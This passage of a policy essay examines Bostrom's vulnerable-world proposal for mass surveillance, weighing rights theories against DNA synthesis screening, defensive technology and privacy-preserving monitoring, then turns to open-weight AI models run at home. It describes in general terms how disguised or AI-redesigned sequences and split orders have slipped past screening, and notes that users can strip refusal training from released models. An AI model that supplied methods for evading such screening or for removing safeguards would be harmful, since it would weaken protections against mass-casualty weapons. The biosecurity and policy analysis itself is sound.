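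Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other events. Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reminded some participants that the government monitors online activity, then asked all of them how willing they were to discuss a political post on Facebook. The reminder made people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. If that result holds more widely, public support for surveillance would not prevent self-censorship and might even accompany it. However, the study measured only what participants said they would do.

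Together these studies are fairly good evidence that awareness of surveillance changes some people's behavior, at least for a while. They do not measure the loss of ideas that people would otherwise have had, which is Richards's main worry. The conditions they studied also differ from life in the Panopticon. Wikipedia readers in 2013 knew only that someone might be able to see their browsing, whereas people who wore cameras all day would know that software was monitoring them. The effect could be far larger, or people could get used to the cameras and forget about them.

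### Power that nobody abuses

Republican political philosophers (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) define freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their life. Philip Pettit, who developed the modern version, gives the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill and has reason to flatter him and stay out of trouble.

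The objection is that if the authorities can watch anyone at any time and nobody can stop them, people are dominated even if the authorities behave perfectly.

The objection applies only to unchecked power. Republicans accept that a state needs power, provided citizens can challenge how officials use it. Surveillance need not dominate anyone if courts can block an investigation, victims can sue, and voters can abolish the system. These checks are hardest to maintain when officials cannot reveal what they are looking for.

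Weapons that are easy to make also create domination, because if any neighbor could destroy the city, everyone would live at the mercy of everyone else. A republican therefore has to compare dependence on the state with dependence on other people, and could reasonably prefer to depend on a state under strong legal control rather than on thousands of anonymous people who are under no such control.

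### Treating everyone as a suspect

In criminal law, the presumption of innocence means that the state may not punish people until it has proved their guilt. Surveillance does not punish anyone, so it does not violate the presumption in this narrow sense. But many people take the presumption more broadly to mean that the state should leave citizens alone unless it has a specific reason to suspect them, and watching everyone conflicts with that.

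Airport security is a possible counterexample. Guards scan every bag without suspecting its owner, and few passengers feel accused. Searching everyone can be more respectful than searching only those who look suspicious, because it does not single out a minority. But the Panopticon would never end and nobody could opt out of it, whereas an airport scan lasts a few minutes, covers only the bag, and can be avoided by people who object strongly enough to take a train.

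A milder objection is that enforcement makes trust less valuable. People value a friend partly because the friend could betray them and chooses not to. Bostrom expects the opposite effect, because people may be more willing to deal with strangers who they know cannot get away with a crime. But in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found that areas of East Germany where the secret police had more informers still had lower trust after reunification. Those informers were neighbors and colleagues who reported to a dictatorship, so cameras under an honest government might do less damage. A system that stopped only mass murder would also leave people free to break promises, so most everyday trust would survive.

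### A hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter

Bostrom predicts that once several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter, which goes beyond surveillance. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone whom unreliable evidence suggests has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The two are nearly equivalent, because a group of people who each have a 1 percent chance would include about 99 innocent people for every plotter. He presents these as measures that frightened states might take, and does not say that states would be right to take them.

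The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 91 percent. Bostrom's frightened public reverses this preference and treats a wrongful release as a hundred times as bad as a wrongful detention, which changes the relative weight by a factor of a thousand. Blackstone was writing about thieves and ordinary murderers, however, whereas ten people who could each destroy a city might kill ten million.

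Whether the policy is defensible depends on what kind of protection rights give.

*If rights are interests to be weighed like any others*, the policy is easy to defend. Suppose each plotter would kill a million people, and that life in prison is as bad as death. Jailing a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter then prevents ten thousand times as much harm as it causes. But the same reasoning would justify jailing almost a million innocent people per plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that is nearly everyone in the world. Those who weigh rights this way can reply that such extremes would never be necessary, because house arrest or close monitoring would do far less harm.

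*If rights are absolute*, the state may never knowingly punish an innocent person, however many lives are at stake. Ordinary courts also imprison some innocent people, but they believe that each person they convict is guilty. Officials who detained people with a 1 percent probability of guilt would believe that nearly all of them were innocent. An absolutist might still allow detention as quarantine. Governments isolate people who may carry a dangerous disease, even if most turn out to be healthy, and do not blame them. Detainees would then be entitled to comfortable conditions, compensation and a quick release once investigators had cleared them.

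*If rights yield above a threshold*, the state may override them only to prevent a sufficiently large harm. Many philosophers prefer this view because it forbids sacrificing one person to save two but does not require letting a city die. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who strongly defended individual rights, left open whether they may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is a thousand deaths, officials may jail an innocent person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999.

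The threshold view also doesn't settle whether to count the lives saved by each detention or by all of them together. Suppose a weapon would kill 5,000 people and the threshold is a thousand. Detaining one person with a 1 percent chance of using it saves 50 lives on average, which is too few, but detaining a hundred such people saves 5,000, which is enough. A defender of rights would probably say that the state has to justify itself to each prisoner separately, and would forbid the detentions. If the weapon would kill a million people, each detention saves 10,000 lives on average and meets the threshold either way.

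Public support does not settle whether watching everyone is wrong. *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies* cites research suggesting that people under threat are generally more willing to give up freedom for security, so Bostrom's prediction is plausible. The paper also notes that people who strongly value liberty often reject the trade whatever the threat. And a majority may accept the policy because they expect other people to go to prison.

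A better argument is that everyone might agree to the policy before knowing whom it would affect. Suppose 80 plotters would each kill a million of the world's 8 billion people. Without detention, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. Detention would prevent the attacks but imprison 8,000 innocent people, which gives each person a 1 in a million chance of wrongful imprisonment. Almost anyone would choose the second risk. But the argument works only if that risk is spread evenly. If the people flagged are mostly microbiologists or members of one religion, those groups bear nearly all the risk of wrongful imprisonment in order to protect everyone else.

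Another argument for more surveillance is that it could reduce detention. Bostrom suggests that states might jail people on weak evidence because they lack a complete monitoring system. If they could watch suspects closely enough to intervene, they would have much less reason to imprison them.

### What if the catastrophe is only possible?

If several cities had already been destroyed, nobody would doubt the danger. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes preparing before anyone knows whether such a weapon can exist, and the moral case for that is weaker. In his Gifford Lectures on terrorism, Michael Ignatieff accepted preventive detention as a lesser evil that a democracy might need, and asked whether its limits could hold if terrorists acquired weapons of mass destruction. He was asking how governments should respond to such a threat, not whether people should live permanently as if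 it had already arrived.

The threshold view still fails if the harm is multiplied by its probability. Huemer calculates that if humanity could last another million years, 100 trillion more people might live, so a one in a million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. That would exceed any plausible threshold. Since almost every government decision might change the risk of extinction by that much, rights would almost never protect anyone. Defenders of rights therefore need another condition, such as a minimum probability or an imminent danger.

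*D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, from a European research project on surveillance, makes the justification for surveillance depend on both the size and the imminence of the threat, and requires more justification for using it to prevent crimes than to investigate them. Requiring imminence is sensible for ordinary terrorism but could be fatal against an engineered pathogen, because the danger might become imminent only when it was too late to act. But dropping that requirement entirely would allow permanent surveillance on the basis of any catastrophe someone could imagine.

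Those who weigh rights like other interests need no such condition, but uncertainty weakens their case too. If constant monitoring made life 1 percent worse for 8 billion people, that would be equivalent to losing 80 million years of life every year. If devastation killed 1.2 billion people who each had 40 years left, the loss would be 48 billion years. Surveillance would then have to reduce the chance of devastation by at least 1 in 600 every year to be worthwhile. That is easy to believe once someone has published a simple recipe for a nuclear bomb, but much harder in a year when nobody knows of one.

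A more defensible approach is to expand surveillance only as evidence of the danger grows. While the danger is speculative, a government could prepare laws, train investigators and monitor particular materials. It would monitor the general public only after independent experts had confirmed a specific threat. This would give less protection against a weapon that appeared without warning. *'Personal Health Surveillance'* argues that surveillance of a whole population has to be proportionate even if a democratic majority supports it. Proportionality also depends on the alternatives. However severe the harm, it would not justify watching everyone if a state could prevent nearly as much of it by watching a few laboratories and suppliers.

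## Can the danger be reduced without watching everyone?

Bostrom rejects each narrower protection because he can describe a weapon it would fail to stop. A government would also want to know how much of the likely danger each protection removes. Controls on scarce materials reduce how many people can attack, and defenses such as vaccines reduce how many people each attack kills.

Bostrom himself recommends several narrower measures against biological weapons, including background checks on some laboratory staff and licenses for amateur biologists. He would also prefer to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than to let people buy their own synthesis machines. Governments have instead chosen to leave the machines on sale and check what people make with them.

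### How a DNA order is checked

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it online from a company that builds it from nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and ships it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that researchers still consider this step, where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material, the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. DNA synthesis could therefore be a point of control, as uranium enrichment is for nuclear weapons, although DNA is far easier to make than enriched uranium.

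Software first compares each short stretch of the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, so good software also compares the proteins the order would produce. A match doesn't prove that the order is dangerous, because harmful microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. A specialist therefore reviews what the software flags.

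Suppliers also check their customers. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes British guidance under which customers are supposed to declare any sequence of concern in advance and show that they have a legitimate use for it. The supplier verifies their identity for every order, asks them to update their details every 18 months, and requires proof of legal authorization for some organisms.

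Screening DNA orders would produce far fewer false alarms than the High-tech Panopticon. If a million people order DNA and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, investigators have to clear a thousand innocent people. At the same error rate, watching everyone would flag 8 million. Most of the thousand would be scientists who could explain their work in a phone call, and investigators would not have to film them at home.

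### How often does screening fail?

In a test made public in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The suppliers' screening was easy to get past at the time, but a stranger might have had less success, because a supplier who looked up the buyers might have been reassured to find that they were biosecurity researchers.

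Artificial intelligence creates another problem, because it can change a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its function. In a 2025 paper in Science, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the variants. After the developers issued patches, the programs caught an average of 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 percent would have been harmful.

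Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then cut such variants into short fragments and tested the four patched programs on them. Two programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. These results are encouraging, but Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other kinds of screening. Comparing orders with known threats becomes less effective as new threats resemble them less.

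Good software helps only if suppliers use it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder in this area: more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who ordered from one supplier at random would then have a 28 percent chance of receiving the order, and one who tried five would have an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.72^5) of receiving at least one.

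But if suppliers who refuse a suspicious order also report it to the police, an attacker has only a 28 percent chance of getting the material before anyone raises an alarm. Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who knew would go to one of them, no matter how careful the others were.

### The rules in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute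 of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorized, so DNA made in-house gets the same check as mail orders. This matters because Bostrom's preferred arrangement, with no private machines at all, is probably no longer an option.

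The largest gap is that the policy does not bind people who receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that such people do 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, describes other gaps. Esvelt worries that attackers could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that DNA can be altered without being synthesized from scratch. Even so, Esvelt welcomes the policy because it makes misuse harder.

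Congress could close some of these gaps by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require screening no matter who the customer is. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the bill would set fines of up to $750,000 and require suppliers to support a method of detecting split orders that protects customers' privacy. The idea has broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favor of mandatory screening, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA.

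Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law. The European Union is further along. Mehta and Hopkins describe a proposed act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with penalties of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue. They expect it to be adopted in 2027.

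China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry consortium whose members promise to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to comply with American law to sell to them, so Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. An attacker who knew which suppliers to use could still order through the rest of the market.

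Screening is cheap compared with watching 8 billion people. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio is unreliable because it depends on how many attacks screening would prevent, which nobody knows. Screening also doesn't protect against nuclear weapons, poison gas, or a pathogen that someone takes from nature or steals from a laboratory.

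### Building the defenses first

A defense that works against the weapon itself helps no matter how the attacker obtained the weapon. This is the main attraction of differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom points out that the policy makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order matters. A broad vaccine could save many more lives if it arrived five years before an easy method of engineering viruses than if it arrived five years after.

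A partial defense can be enough to end an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects *R* others on average. If masks, clean air and other measures block a fraction *c* of infections, that number falls to *R* × (1 − *c*), and the epidemic dies out once it is below one. If *R* is 3, blocking 70 percent of infections lowers the number to 0.9 and ends the epidemic, but blocking 60 percent lowers it only to 1.2, so the disease keeps spreading. If *R* is 10, the measures would have to block more than 90 percent.

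Early detection multiplies the benefit. If infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed 30 days sooner will have about a thousandth as many cases (1/2^10). Neither measure requires identifying the attacker, and both work equally well against a natural disease or a laboratory accident.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a broader program called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that make the world easier to defend, such as air filtration, vaccines, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. He also argues that people look for a strong ruler to protect them when attack is easier than defense, and that good defenses let smaller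 communities remain independent. If he is right, technologies such as air filtration would reduce the demand for a surveillance state as well as the danger from pathogens.

Buterin does not think defense is enough for every danger. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he considers what to do if very powerful AI arrives before the world is ready. He would start with legal liability. If stronger measures were needed, he suggests building controls into industrial-scale computing hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. International bodies would have to keep approving the hardware's operation, and they could only approve all of it or none. This would be much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, but Buterin, who dislikes central control, is still proposing it for a general-purpose technology.

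The harder problem for d/acc is who will pay for safety. Nielsen notes that markets undersupply it because much of the benefit goes to people who did not buy it. For example, a restaurant owner might be able to install air filters for $10,000 that would be worth $4,000 to the restaurant and $20,000 to people who would otherwise catch a disease from its customers. The owner has good reason to decline, but everyone together is then $14,000 worse off than if the filters were installed.

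One remedy Nielsen discusses is a tax on technologies that harm others, including a possible "AI danger tax". Such a tax is relatively easy to set for damage that has already occurred but very hard to set for a catastrophe that may never happen. Buterin favors new ways of funding public goods. In quadratic funding, which he helped devise, a central fund adds to a project's donations until the total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. A project that a hundred people give $1 each receives $10,000, while a project that one person gives $100 receives only $100. Because the method rewards wide support, it suits air filters better than a laboratory safeguard that only specialists understand. People can also exploit it by opening many false accounts.

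Governments can also pay for defenses. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in British government funding and company commitments for using AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats. Google DeepMind has developed a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, it could give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship. An attacker could use a design tool that adds no watermark, so the watermark would mostly help suppliers clear honest customers faster.

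Differential development fails where no affordable defense exists, as with nuclear explosions, and where the same technology helps both attackers and defenders. Faster DNA synthesis, for example, helps both vaccine makers and people planning an attack. Someone has to decide whether to speed it up or slow it down, usually before anyone knows whether it will help defenders or attackers more.

### Resilience and the time to prepare

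Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare nonproliferation, which means trying to keep a dangerous capability in few hands, with resilience, which means expecting the capability to spread and preparing society to limit the damage and recover.

They object to nonproliferation mainly because it is hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and because it makes society brittle, since one failure of the barrier could leave everyone exposed. They also think defenses often work better close to the harm. For example, a request to an AI model for a marketing email doesn't show whether the user will send it to customers or use it for fraud, but an email provider can see that a message with a suspicious link has gone to thousands of strangers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*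 (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

The email example works because fraud is common and each case does limited damage. Banks and email providers have seen millions of attempts and improved after each one. Resilience therefore works well against frequent harms of moderate size, and it can make a catastrophe smaller. But a pathogen that can kill billions might leave no chance to learn from the first attack, so societies have to prepare for such weapons before anyone uses them.

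Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should prepare for dangerous AI capabilities before they become widely available. She observes that a new capability is expensive when it first appears and then gets cheaper until almost anyone can have it. She calls the period in between an "adaptation buffer", and thinks that trying to prolong it forever would fail or require very intrusive controls. The first model with a dangerous capability would be a warning that cheap versions are coming.

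The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. If a capability first costs *C*₀ and the cost drops by a factor of *r* each year, the cost will reach *C*₁ in log(*C*₀/*C*₁) / log *r* years. Falling from $100 million to $100,000 takes three years if costs drop tenfold a year, and a little over six if they drop threefold. Theft or an open release of the first model would end the buffer immediately.

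The American screening policy suggests that three years would be barely enough. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the old screening rules. They issued the new policy 15 months late, and it does not take full effect until October 2027, almost two and a half years after the order. It took this long even though both parties and much of the industry supported the measure. Toner's strategy is sound for capabilities that start out expensive, but governments would have to move faster than American officials did here. It would not help against the easy nuke, which would cost almost nothing to build as soon as someone published the method.

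### A map of dangerous technologies

Preparation would be much easier if people knew what was coming. Ćirković, who doubts that future inventions are as hard to foresee as Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests, proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies. A useful map would show which inventions depend on which others and where the dangerous ones probably lie. Funders could then avoid some lines of research and start developing defenses for the rest. Such a map could in principle help against any of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, including the accidents and first-strike weapons that monitoring individuals would miss.

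The obvious objection to mapping dangerous technologies is that the map could help attackers. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design. Knowing that a simple method existed was apparently most of the help he needed. The difficulty of getting plutonium prevented people from building the bomb, but a black ball might have no such obstacle.

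Nielsen adds that scientists, himself included, find these puzzles seductive. A project to chart the worst inventions would attract the people most able to work out the details, and some of them might want to prove they were right.

The objection is more serious the more detailed the map is. The scientists who warned about mirror life named a whole class of organism that nobody could yet make, and they could explain the danger without giving a recipe. Publicizing a danger that broad and remote probably does more good than harm, because funders and regulators need to know about it and attackers cannot yet act on it. A detailed map of methods that a small group could use next year would be far more dangerous, and keeping it secret would require trusting everyone who had seen it, which was Szilard's problem. Nobody has drawn a general map of either kind, and even a very good one would have gaps,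 because researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of possible inventions.

### Monitoring that reveals less

Some monitoring may still be necessary, but it does not have to give one authority a view of everything. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues propose an alternative in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They argue that people often give up more information than a task requires, for three reasons. Whoever receives a copy of the data can use it for something else. Facts come bundled together, so a customer who shows a driver's license to prove her age also reveals her address. And any authority that prevents misuse needs another authority to supervise it.

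Structured transparency means designing a system so that each party learns only what it legitimately needs and no party can operate the system alone. Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which DNA screening can illustrate:

- *Input privacy*: the screening service can check an order without being able to read it.
- *Output privacy*: nobody can work backward from the result to the customer's secret research.
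- *Input verification*: the service can be sure that the sequence it checked is the one the supplier will make.
- *Output verification*: the customer can be sure that the service ran the agreed check and nothing else.
- *Flow governance*: no single person can change who learns what.

Part of this already exists in SecureDNA, a free screening service that Esvelt helped to found. It encrypts each order so that its servers can compare the sequence with a list of hazards without seeing it. The supplier does not see the list either, which keeps the list from becoming a catalog of weapons. This is a success for structured transparency, but the task is easy, since the service only has to determine whether a sequence resembles something on the list.

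Flow governance often relies on splitting a key. Suppose seven independent organizations each hold a part, and any five together can unlock a person's records. If each has a 10 percent chance of joining in an abuse, the chance that at least five would is about 0.02 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. And if each is unavailable in an emergency 10 percent of the time, at least five will still be available about 97 percent of the time. But both figures assume that the organizations act independently, and a government that can arrest all seven can get the whole key.

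In 2021 Apple announced a system closer to general surveillance, which would compare photographs being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud storage with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the number of matches passed a threshold, and the list would contain only images supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. Critics replied that governments could demand that other images be added, such as political ones, and that users could not see what was on the list. Apple postponed the system within weeks and abandoned it the following year.

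The same difficulty would arise with a list of signs that someone is preparing mass destruction. Attackers could study the list if it were public, but if it were secret, citizens would have to trust that it covered only weapons. Independent inspectors could check it for them, which is better than nothing but again raises the question of who supervises the inspectors.

Nielsen has the most ambitious version of the idea, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. It would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some institutional, since nobody can prove mathematically how officials will behave.

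Nielsen has two reasons for hope. Technology companies know far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet they have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. Existing surveillance systems also have obvious faults that designers could correct. They usually have little outside oversight, and they don't divide the work among organizations with different motives. The first reason is the weaker one, because the companies cannot imprison anyone and they operate under laws that a surveillance state could change. The second leaves Nielsen with a research question rather than a design, and nobody has built a surveillance system that corrects these faults.

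Privacy guarantees also do not improve detection. If a perfectly private system reveals only the people it flags, and it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the world's population, it exposes 8 million innocent people, while the High-tech Panopticon exposes all 8 billion. This protects the privacy of nearly everyone, but the police still have those 8 million people to investigate, and the system misses as many plotters as it would without the privacy guarantees.

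### Should citizens watch the watchers?

The science-fiction writer David Brin takes the opposite approach to privacy. In *The Transparent Society* (1998) he argues that cameras will spread whatever the law says, so what matters is who can see the pictures. He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. Only the police see the pictures in the first city, while in the second any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. He expects the second city to remain free because its citizens will catch officials who abuse their power.

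The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that openness on both sides does not make the sides equal. A police officer who demands someone's identification can look that person up in a database and make an arrest. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Information is more useful to whoever already has more power, so Schneier wants the law to protect individuals' privacy and force governments to be open.

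Brin answered that citizens have always won their freedom by holding the powerful to account, and that they cannot do this without seeing what the powerful do. Some evidence supports him. In 2020 a teenager filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and the video contradicted the first police account and helped to convict the officer. But the video led to a conviction because courts were willing to act on it. Under a government that controls the courts, citizens might see abuses perfectly well and still be unable to do anything about them.

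No country has built Brin's second city, where everyone can use the surveillance cameras. Bystanders' phones and police body cameras provide parts of it, though police departments usually decide which body-camera footage to release. If the system were used to prevent mass destruction, millions more people might notice a suspicious neighbor, but an attacker could use the same cameras to see where the police were and how a laboratory worked. Officials would therefore have good reason to close some cameras to the public, and they would probably begin with the ones that show their own activities.

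### Is a general solution needed?

Bostrom replies to all these proposals that targeted measures give only "partial protection against a limited set of possible black balls". This is true, since neither DNA screening nor air filters would stop a nuclear bomb or help against an invention that nobody has imagined.

But partial protections reduce the added benefit of surveillance. Suppose the risk of devastation from Type-1 weapons is 10 percent over a century. Suppose also that narrow measures remove three quarters of the risk from fields experts already recognize as dangerous but none of the rest, and that surveillance would remove half of the remaining risk.

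| Share of the risk in known fields | Risk left after narrow measures | Further reduction from surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow measures | 10% | 5 points |
| 10% | 9.25% | 4.6 points |
| 50% | 6.25% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 3.25% | 1.6 points |

If tyranny and devastation are equally bad and surveillance does no other harm, the last column also shows the largest added risk of lasting tyranny worth accepting. Someone who thinks surveillance adds 2 points to that risk should support it if half the danger comes from unknown fields, and oppose it if only a tenth does.

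History does not settle what share of dangerous technologies people can foresee. Almost nobody foresaw nuclear weapons before the 1930s, which supports Bostrom's view. But twelve years passed between Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the first bomb, and scientists described mirror life long before anyone could make it. Nearly all of today's leading candidates for a dangerous new technology are in biology, but that list omits any that no one has thought of.

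Surveillance is also less general than Bostrom's argument requires, because its operators could not tell the software to look for a weapon nobody had imagined. The advantage of the High-tech Panopticon is that officials could redirect it within hours of learning about a new recipe, while a new system of supply controls takes years to create. But officials can also update existing supply controls quickly. NIST will maintain the American list of dangerous genetic sequences, and adding one takes far less time than creating the policy did. The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest for weapons that people can make quickly from common materials in a field without controls, but those weapons also leave the police the least time to arrive.

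## Does running AI at home give individuals the means of mass destruction?

DNA suppliers can refuse a customer, but no company sees what a person asks an AI model running on a home computer. If such a model could supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack, millions of people might be able to make an existing kind of weapon that now takes rare skills.

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their requests to the company's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Inference means running a trained model, and personal AI inference means running one on a computer the user owns or controls, so no provider sees the requests.

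Most people who run AI at home have ordinary reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Price is another reason. Mozilla's chief technology officer says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks.

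A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. AISI points out that developers lose these options permanently once they release the weights, because people can keep copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. A released model, like a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn, can't be taken back. Users can also remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

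### What can a private person run?

Memory is the main limit on running AI at home. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of its parameters in memory. The space they take up in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers often use 16 bits, but users can round each parameter to 8 or 4 bits (quantization), which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and one with 2.8 trillion takes up 1,400 gigabytes.

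A good laptop or gaming computer can run smaller AI models. In August, DeLong (2026), in *Going Deeply into the Weeds & Standing Up a New Local LLM*, tested four models on a high-end MacBook Pro, including the newly released Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters. A year earlier, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

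A costly workstation can run larger models than a gaming PC, but these are still well short of the best. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using an RTX 6000 Pro, a card with 96 gigabytes of memory, in a small software business. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis does not trust the Qwen models to work unsupervised because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up. Both faults are worst when people compress the models to fit a gaming card. This is one person's experience with business software, but it suggests that test scores overstate what small models can do.

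The largest open-weight models are too large for either machine. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would fill 15 of Ellis's cards, or 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

Hardly anyone has that much hardware at home, but people can rent it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used data-center chips in the cloud for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of another leading Chinese model. A private person could do the same. The rental company would know who was paying and could switch the machine off, but it would not normally read the requests. Renting is less private than running a model at home but much more private than using the developer's own service.

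Someone who only wants advice doesn't need a fast computer. In the largest laboratory trial so far, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which even a slow home computer could answer. An AI agent that works by itself needs far more computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) for one simulated cyberattack, which would take nearly 12 days on a computer that handled 100 tokens a second.

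### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Its *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

The gap may be longer than four months. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, which would make the true gap wider still.

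The table gives Epoch AI's scores for some models that researchers used in studies of biological risk, and for some later models. Each score is uncertain by several points.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 141 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Closed | 143 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba) | February 2026 | Hosted version of an open model | 145 |
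| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Closed | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 148 |
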